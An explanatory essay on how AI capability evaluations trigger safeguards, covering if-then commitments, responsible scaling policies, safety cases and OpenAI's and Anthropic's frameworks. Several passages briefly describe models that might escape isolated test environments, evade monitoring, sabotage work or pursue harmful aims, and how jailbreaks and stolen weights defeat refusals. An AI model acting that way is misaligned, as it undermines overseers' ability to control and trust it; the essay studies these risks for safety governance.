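# Capability evaluations as triggers for AI safeguards

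## What is a capability evaluation supposed to trigger?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run many such tests for commercial reasons, such as learning how well a model writes software. They also test for abilities that could do grave damage, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Starting in 2023, the companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier developers, publicly promised to add protections, hold back a release or stop training if these tests produced certain results.

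### Testing the model and testing the safeguards

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind on its Claude 3 model. It gave one group of people access to the model and a control group access to Google, then compared how well they answered harmful questions about biology. Researchers call this a human uplift trial because it measures how much a model improves on what people can do without it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) reproduces Anthropic's account of the results. People using a version of Claude 3 without safeguards were slightly more accurate than people with internet search alone, and they took less time. People using the version with safeguards showed no change on either measure.

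The trial combined two tests. The capability evaluation compared the unprotected model with a search engine to measure what the model can contribute. The second test compared the protected model with a search engine to see whether the safeguards work, at least against people who behave as the participants did. The model could add a little to what a search engine provides, and the safeguards kept users from getting that extra help.

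Anthropic (2023) gave a reason for keeping these questions separate in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who stole the model could almost certainly train away its refusals for less than one per cent of the original training cost, so a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Capability testers therefore have to get past the refusals, using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out everything the model can do. This is called elicitation. Anthropic prescribed a separate exercise for testing the safeguards, called red-teaming, in which experts attack the version of the model that users would get, with its protections switched on.

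A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model, through trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and restrictions on who has access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. The trigger is the finding, or the failure to rule out a capability, that starts the promised response. A model can cross a threshold without any trigger occurring, because the threshold is defined by the model's actual ability and the trigger is an event inside a company, usually a test score and somebody's judgement of it.

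A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability evaluations to safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes such frameworks as setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities "may require additional scrutiny and/or safeguards". The word "may" leaves open what must happen when a model reaches a threshold, and frameworks differ on this.

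### The parts of an if-then commitment

Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluations, explains one such commitment in detail. He wrote the example himself rather than taking it from a company's policy, so that commercial and legal considerations would not make it less clear.

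Only a small percentage of people know how to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and few of them would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a relative novice remotely by answering questions and looking at pictures of the work. If a model could give the same help, any determined user would have such a coach. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis to test, and he acknowledges that specialists disagree about how much an individual could achieve with biological weapons in particular.

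He calls the capability that sets off the commitment a tripwire, known in the frameworks as a capability threshold. The tripwire here is the ability to give a malicious actor interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly defines the actor as someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A substantial chance is, for instance, more than 10 per cent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a point of reference.

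Nobody can test for this directly, because the ideal experiment would give ordinary people basic equipment, the model and an instruction to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Testers use approximations instead. They can ask participants to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat channel, to learn which steps advice helps with most, and then build quicker tests from the transcripts. The easiest approach, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to test how well the model answers questions about chemistry and biology, or helps a person answer them.

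A model that does badly on such question sets is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the real work, which is far harder than answering questions, but a model that does well may still be a poor coach. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, concludes that easy tests can reassure a developer only while models are weak. He proposes that developers also design "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed these might still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer would have no practical way to show that. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

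The safeguards the developer must then have in place address two weaknesses of current models. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, or talk it out of its refusals, so the commitment allows deployment only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, so the commitment allows storage only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Karnofsky suggests that a red team, perhaps from outside the company, test the deployment protections and certify them only if its own attacks fail. The storage condition conflicts with publishing a model's weights, since publication makes them available to everyone. Karnofsky sees a case for a rule against open release of models with this capability, but he considers the benefits of open models large and does not settle the question.

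A developer that cannot provide both protections should delay deploying the model, or even storing it, until it can. This condition is so strict that a company would already be violating it if it discovered the capability only in a finished model. Karnofsky therefore expects that keeping the promise would mean pausing development at the first warning signs. Commitments can allow for this by including a buffer. The developer sets an alert level, which is a test score below the capability threshold, and begins its response when a model reaches that score.

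### One score under different rules

An evaluation score has no consequence until a rule attaches one to it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, shows this clearly because it leaves the thresholds blank. One entry names ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, and lists some scores for comparison: 79 per cent for a human expert, 73.1 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4 per cent for its GPT-4o, both models from 2024. Suppose one company sets the threshold at 50 per cent and another at 65. If each has a model that scores 57 per cent, the first must begin a much more demanding programme of testing, while the second may carry on as before. The template's security and deployment requirements depend on what this further testing finds or cannot rule out.

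Companies also attached different consequences to similar findings. Karnofsky compares how the framework texts of 2023 and 2024 treated a model that gives someone with basic training real help towards making a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework ruled out deployment until safeguards had reduced the risk from "high" to "medium". Anthropic's policy called for a specified set of measures for security and against misuse. Google DeepMind's framework listed possible measures and let the company choose among them case by case. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

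Within a single policy, too, the same score could lead to different actions, depending on how far the security work had advanced and what the company's analysts concluded. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test reached its trigger and the stronger security measures already existed, the company would activate them and continue training. If they did not exist, it would pause training and investigate. If the investigation showed that the test had been too conservative, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

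*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found that many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would decide or determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) defines a responsible scaling policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR wanted every such policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation and response, which correspond closely to the parts of Karnofsky's example. METR also added accountability, so that outsiders could check whether a company was keeping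 its promises.

Anthropic had already adopted one by then. Its policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Anthropic borrowed the structure from the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each AI safety level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with the protections it requires. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect was its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company could not meet the safety procedures for the level concerned. Anthropic loosened that promise in 2026. Its chief executive explained the reasoning behind the policy at the summit. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023)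 said that general progress in AI is predictable, but that nobody can say when a model will acquire a specific skill. He compared the situation to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power.

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed voluntary commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and set out what it would do on reaching them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.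 They do not have to use capability thresholds, and may also define thresholds by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

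### Why developers and their critics could both accept it

Strong safeguards are burdensome. Securing weights against capable thieves takes long preparation, no one yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable, and delaying a release postpones any good the model would do. In 2023 people disagreed sharply about whether any model would soon be dangerous enough to justify these burdens. They could support an if-then commitment without settling that disagreement. Those who expected dangerous capabilities soon could expect the safeguards soon, while those who thought the danger remote could expect to do little beyond running the tests. METR made this broad appeal its leading argument, and added in parentheses that the argument held only if the evaluations were sufficiently accurate.

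The same reasoning limits where such a commitment makes sense. Karnofsky observes that a developer can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a tripwire. He also doesn't think such commitments suit harms that build up through many small incidents, which society may do better to notice and correct as they occur.

Proponents also expected the promise to change what companies did long before any trigger fired. A developer that has named the safeguards it will need can work out how long they take to build and hire accordingly. Amodei reported that Anthropic's security and red-teaming groups, among others, had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level's requirements in time. Governments could also watch voluntary policies in use before writing their own rules.

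METR and Karnofsky claimed less for responsible scaling policies than later enthusiasm might suggest. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones pressed ahead, and it suggested a clause allowing a developer to continue in that situation if it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky conceded that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough. METR also said that a responsible scaling policy commits a developer to succeed at information security, monitoring and research on making models safe if it wants to keep building more capable models, and does not replace that work.

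## Does an evaluation prevent harm by itself?

Engineers in older industries distinguish between finding a problem and stopping it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in manufacturing, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and the company's existing controls against each. *Process Controls*, a post on a forum for quality professionals, gives the usual definitions. A prevention control removes the cause of a failure or makes the failure rarer. A detection control identifies the cause or the failure once it has appeared. More generally, a preventive control stops a hazard from causing harm, while a detection control reveals the hazard but relies on something else to stop it.

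### Sensors, valves and walls

Suppose an operator pumps too much fuel into a storage tank, and the fuel could spill and catch fire. A sensor near the top measures the level, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts off the flow. The sensor alone is a detection control. If the valve sticks open, the fuel will spill even though the sensor's reading is correct. The tank may also stand inside a bund, a wall that contains spilled fuel even if nobody has noticed the spill.

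*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) uses tank overfilling to explain how to draw a bow-tie diagram. The diagram shows the causes of an accident on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers across the paths between them. An active barrier must detect, decide and act, so the tank's sensor, controller and valve together make one barrier. Companies often count these parts as separate barriers. One drilling contractor's diagram showed 20 barriers before the accident and 32 after it, and Johnson and colleagues warn that such long lists can convince managers that no accident is possible.

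Rowe and Shaw, in *Are You as Safe as You Think You Are?*, count something as a barrier only if it can eliminate or greatly reduce a danger on its own. By that standard, they write, "detection on its own is not a barrier". They also require barriers to be independent. Two kinds of flame detector that report to the same control panel count as one barrier, because a fault in the panel disables both. When they redrew companies' diagrams by these rules, more than ten supposed barriers on one path sometimes shrank to two or three. Some experienced engineers and managers told Rowe and Shaw that they now felt less sure of their plant's safety.

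In an AI company, the capability evaluation corresponds to the sensor, the staff who judge the result under the company's framework to the controller, and the safeguard to the valve. A developer may run five biology tests and send all the results to one committee, which relies on one unfinished set of filters. The extra tests make it more likely that somebody notices a dangerous ability, but they don't help if the committee fails to act or the filters don't work.

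### Taking away the response

A capability evaluation prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. A developer might learn from its tests that a model can coach a novice through making a weapon, then file the result and release the model as planned. Users could then get exactly the help they would have got if nobody had run the tests.

Car makers apply the same rule in their FMEA manual. According to a correction sheet for the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), if a team records "No Action Taken" against a possible failure, the risk of failure has not changed. The manual also defines a "fault tolerant time interval", the shortest time a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event. Unless both the monitoring and the response happen within that interval, the team must rate the monitoring "Not Effective", as it would if there were no monitoring.

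General standards for risk management also separate assessing a risk from reducing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk evaluation as comparing what an organisation has learned about a risk with criteria it set beforehand, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation must reduce the risk and assess it again. For reducing risk, safety standards rank design that removes the hazard first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, who may ignore it. A capability evaluation is part of the assessment, so any reduction in risk has to come from one of these other measures.

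Testing is still necessary, because a safeguard that starts only in response to a test result won't start without the test. In FMEA, detection counts as a "control", so it is correct to call an evaluation one. But it is a mistake to count an evaluation as protection before checking that its result leads to a response.

### Multiplying detection by response

In practice a response is rarely certain or entirely absent. For a model that has in fact crossed a capability threshold, a simple formula combines the two parts:

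protection = chance that the evaluation detects the crossing × chance that an effective response is complete in time, given detection

If the detection chance is 0.9 and the response chance is 0.7, both invented for illustration, protection is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Out of 100 models that had crossed the threshold, the company would identify 90 and contain 63 of those in time. It would miss 10 and respond to the other 27 too late or with safeguards that failed. The company would therefore have already identified most of the 37 unprotected models.

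Perfect detection would raise protection only to 0.70, because the response would still fail three times in ten. With detection left at 0.9, raising the response chance by the same 0.1, to 0.8, would give 0.72, and raising it to 0.9 would give 0.81. Raising the lower of the two chances always adds more protection than raising the higher one by the same amount, and protection can never exceed the lower chance.

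The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The response chance applies to cases in which the evaluation has detected the crossing. A company's general record of finishing safeguards on time would be the wrong number if its performance differs in those cases.
- Nothing else protects people. The company responds only to this evaluation and has no safeguard already running, and no user or outside researcher discovers the capability first.
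- A response either succeeds in time or fails. Real safeguards may stop some attackers and let others through.
- The formula covers only models that have crossed the threshold, so it leaves out false alarms and what they cost.

Relaxing the second assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the company also keeps a permanent safeguard that works half the time, whatever the evaluation finds, and that it fails independently of the tests and response. It would catch half of the 37 per cent that the tests and response let through, raising total protection to about 0.815. Adding this safeguard would help about as much as raising the response chance from 0.7 to 0.9.

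Better testing can also help more than the formula suggests. A test that reveals a capability earlier raises the response chance as well as the detection chance, because engineers have more time to finish the safeguard. Better accuracy does not raise the response chance if it comes too late to change the schedule.

### Release gates with a default of "no"

A company can forbid the release of a model until it passes its evaluations. A dangerous model then stays inside the company without anyone having to build a new safeguard, so it seems natural to call the evaluation a barrier. This gives defenders of evaluations a good reply to the claim that testing stops nothing.

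The benefit of an evaluation depends on what happens when there is no clear answer. The table compares the two possible defaults for a model that has crossed the threshold, assuming the company follows its rule.

| Outcome of testing | Release unless the test raises an alarm | No release until the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| The test reveals the capability | Held back | Held back |
| Nobody has run or finished the test | Released | Held back |
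| The result is ambiguous | Released | Held back |
| The test misses the capability | Released | Released |

A default of "no" protects people in the two middle rows, where the company doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous. Safety cases in other industries start from the same default. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise.

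The rule blocks the model's release, and the test gives the company grounds for lifting the block. If the company scrapped the rule and kept the test, it could release the model whatever the score. With the rule but no test, it would release nothing, which is just as safe but of no use to customers.

The test still matters a great deal here. Holding back a model takes far less work than building a reliable filter, so if a company sincerely keeps its gate, the chance that it responds to a detection could be close to 1. The chance of preventing a dangerous model's release would then be close to the chance of detection, 0.9 in the example, and only a better test could raise it much further. This seems to me the strongest argument for counting evaluations as safeguards, but it works only because the gate already provides the response.

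A safeguard also has to work when someone wants to bypass it. Rowe and Shaw score barriers on several qualities, including whether they fail safe and whether staff can override them. A barrier that staff are known to have overridden scores zero overall. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports that the car industry's FMEA manual ranks technical controls above those that rely on people's compliance. A written promise not to release a model relies on compliance. A system that blocked publication without approval from a separate safety team would be harder to ignore, although the company could still change it.

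A release gate also does not cover risks that arise before release. Thieves can steal a model that is waiting for its test, and staff may already be using it. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use models internally than about how they release them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that training a powerful model or using it internally could lead to loss of control if the model had harmful aims. To cover those dangers, the developer would need gates before internal use and at points during training.

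### Preparation and public warning

Evaluations may also help before they produce any results. A company that expects to test for a dangerous capability has a reason to hire security staff and design filters in advance, and Amodei reported such hiring at Anthropic in 2023. Much of this pressure to prepare comes from the company's promise to act on the results. Without that promise, a high score on the same tests would create no obligation and so no deadline. A rule tied to a date, or to the amount of computing power used in training, could force a company to prepare without any capability test.

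The test adds a measure of how near the model is to the threshold, which helps the company judge how urgently it needs the safeguards. The measure helps only if staff know where the threshold is. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms that companies define their thresholds too loosely for them to trigger safeguards effectively. Readers could reasonably disagree, for instance, about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An engineer who must have a filter ready by that threshold cannot plan from such a phrase. However early the work begins, people are protected only once the company switches on a working safeguard.

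People outside the company that developed a model can act on published evaluation results. Suppose the company reports that its model can find a certain kind of flaw in widely used software. Software makers can then repair those flaws before attackers have a similar model, even if the developer does nothing else. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge benefits of this kind, such as demonstrating possible misuse and giving governments shared evidence on which to base restrictions, but they list them under uses that do not directly reduce catastrophic risk.

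An evaluation does not seem to prevent harm by itself. The software makers' repair prevents the attack, but the evaluation and its publication make that repair possible. If nobody outside the company can act on the warning, or nobody does, publishing it prevents no more harm than keeping it secret. A company can also run an evaluation without publishing the findings, so a rule requiring publication provides a warning that testing alone does not.

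### When a negative result replaces the safeguards

If tests suggest that a model cannot do something dangerous, the developer may decide that the model needs no further safeguards. Researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) summarises its claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards".

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways of arguing that an AI system is safe, and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, restrictions prevent the theft, as if the robber were in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but reliably would not. In a deference argument, a trusted adviser, such as the head of a security firm, gives an assurance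 that the diamond is safe. Inability and control arguments both concern what the system can do, but an inability argument has to hold even with every restriction removed.

Goemans and colleagues work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the easiest ways a model could help someone do serious damage, such as helping a person with technical skills but no hacking expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it probably cannot help with harder ones. The developer then chooses safe exercises that require the same skills, such as contests to break into a purpose-built system. Finally, the developer tests whether the model enables the non-expert to perform these exercises as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of skill. If it does not, the developer concludes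 that the model poses no unacceptable risk from the kinds of attack considered.

Each step needs its own support. The developer has to show that it found the relevant attacks, that the exercises represent them well and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must remain incapable throughout its use, even as people modify it or it learns. They also require the testers to be roughly as good as real attackers at finding harmful uses. Goemans and colleagues list ways each claim could be false, which they call defeaters, and state that their template does not guarantee safety.

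If a model cannot help an attacker, its lack of ability keeps people safe, whether or not anyone has evaluated it. An evaluation only provides a reason to believe that the model lacks this ability. If the evaluation is wrong, the developer has used it to justify leaving out measures that might have limited the damage. Similarly, a plant owner might decide against building a containment wall around a tank because a survey wrongly reported that the tank contained water.

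In the earlier example, the tests missed 10 of the 100 models that had crossed the threshold. Those 10 would have had no protection if the developer had relied only on the models' apparent inability, but they would have had at least some if it had kept safeguards running regardless of the test results.

#### How strong can the argument be?

Despite this dependence on testing, Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's maximum strength as "strong", meaning that it could reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level without any other argument. That rating depends on a wide margin of safety. Developers can test the model on easier versions of a dangerous task and show that it fails those too, so that a moderate error in testing would not change the conclusion. GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, is one of their examples of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

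Barnett and Thiergart are much less willing to rely on negative results. They argue that a successful test proves a model can do at least that much, but no number of failed tests can establish the most it could do. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. The disagreement depends largely on whether the safety margin can be wide enough to cover what testers fail to find. It plausibly can be for a very weak model, but the margin narrows as models improve. The argument for relying on negative results is therefore weakest for the models that would do the most harm if it were wrong. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds.

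Some inability arguments also depend on safeguards that the short definition leaves out. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes monitoring for new kinds of attack after release, and plans to respond and revise the safety case. Clymer and colleagues note that developers who rely on monitoring must keep the model's weights secure so that they can withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart similarly note that when testers have better access to a model than attackers do, the test results are informative only while attackers lack the same access, which stolen weights would give them. In each case, the negative result supports the conclusion only as long as the security measures hold. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer withdraw the model, so it needs a wider margin.

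Sources differ on where to draw the line between a lack of capability and a safeguard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates systems that cannot cause serious harm from capable systems that somebody has restricted. But its example of the first kind cites training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, which is a safeguard by the definition that Goemans and colleagues use. The distinction matters because Anthropic estimates that thieves could cheaply remove refusal training from a stolen model.

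#### What safety cases require beyond a low score

Buhl and colleagues require a developer making an inability argument to show that the model stayed below the threshold in its framework and to explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to use in the proposed way. In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A low score on a biology test alone comes nowhere near proving that the risk is below that limit. Goemans and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limit because they think linking test scores to a precise level of risk would imply a rigour that the field does not have.

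Buhl and colleagues also give their example an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. A negative result therefore justifies going without extra safeguards only for a limited time and for a particular version of the system.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers relied mainly on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to do the same, but thought such arguments were unlikely to remain the main focus as models grew more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated them weak in "scalability" for the same reason. An AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic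 value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that the tests look for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for a different kind of safety case once models are capable of causing harm.

The developer must then show that its restrictions work or that the model will behave well despite what it can do. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, there were no well-established methods for supporting either claim, and nobody had tested such arguments under real conditions. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still consider it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that its authors never thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

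## What do company frameworks and laws require when a threshold is reached?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for a model that could seriously help someone with modest scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. They differ over what happens once a model reaches that threshold. Most of the frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting deployment or development, but these can range from a fixed rule to the chief executive's judgement. Comparing the frameworks requires asking what counts as the trigger, which safeguard follows and by what stage, who decides, and what the company does when the evidence is unclear.

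### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

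In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could produce a biological threat from start to finish once connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, the High level includes automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The Critical level includes finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them, with no human involved.

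OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment and that a Critical model also needs them during development. In the full framework, the requirements for High models vary by risk area. Any High model needs stronger security during development, because it could be stolen before launch. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have protections against malicious users before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that could escape its isolated test environment or evade monitoring might stop OpenAI from tracking every other risk. For AI self-improvement, the High entry lists only security controls.

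At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard in April 2025. The framework is best read as requiring OpenAI to write the standard and then meet it, because another part requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development. Taken literally, the promise to halt would let development resume once the standard was written, even if OpenAI had not built the safeguards or controls.

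OpenAI first runs automated tests to help decide whether a model has reached a capability level. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with other evidence, such as doubts about a test's methods. It can find that the model has reached the level, find that it hasn't despite a high score, or ask for slower and deeper work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. It promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to reach a level, before any formal finding. It gives no rule for cases that the deeper work leaves unresolved.

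The group then judges the safeguards, using a staff report that matches each plausible route to harm with particular protections, evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the group's involvement. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, so the real check is the board of directors. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

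The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer account of how evaluations and mitigations fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is largely right. OpenAI must set a threshold of effectiveness for every safeguard it chooses, but it picks both the safeguard and the threshold, and it describes its long appendix of possible measures as illustrative. Two careful companies could both promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk and install very different filters.

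#### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), eleven days after concluding that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The revision is meant to combine safeguards for training and deployment. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

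OpenAI added some requirements without waiting for the new text. It now requires stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and it monitors training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The old thresholds stayed in use meanwhile. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework. It released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

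By late September, OpenAI wanted structured safety documents before it continued any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and the framework that would codify them as unfinished. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release.

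OpenAI has also proposed a different kind of trigger for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Under such a rule, an inadequate safeguard would stop work even if no test had found a particular dangerous skill. The proposal does not currently bind any developer.

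### Anthropic before and after its 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so an ambiguous result had the same consequence as one that clearly showed a crossing.

To show this, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and serious threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats required. Elicitation had to match what a realistic attacker could manage. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. A model needed this full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements in technique had accumulated. "Notably" meant a fourfold increase in effective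 compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

Anthropic set required safeguards for each threshold. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the company had to meet its ASL-3 standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard required several layers of defence, red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and prompt repair of any jailbreak. The security standard required protecting the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not against states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. It expected the next threshold, substantial help to a state's weapons programme,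 to require ASL-4 standards, which it had not yet described.

If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready in time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. For instance, Anthropic might block some answers or switch users to a weaker model for sensitive subjects. If interim measures could not give that assurance, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

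#### Version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, now lists two sets of responses for each threshold, one that Anthropic plans to carry out itself and one that it recommends to the whole industry. The company will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally because, it argues, one developer's restraint cannot control the risk from all the others.

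Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry are nearly the same for models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons. It will keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and it expects these to meet the industry recommendation, though it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The plans and recommendations differ more for a model that could help a well-funded team develop a novel weapon by replacing a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. For such a model, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security close to level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic's own plan is to extend protections at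 least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers, so it could follow its plan without meeting its recommendation.

Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic promises to publish what it knows about these systems' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them. The last covers AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates research. For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a published report reviewed by at least one outside expert.

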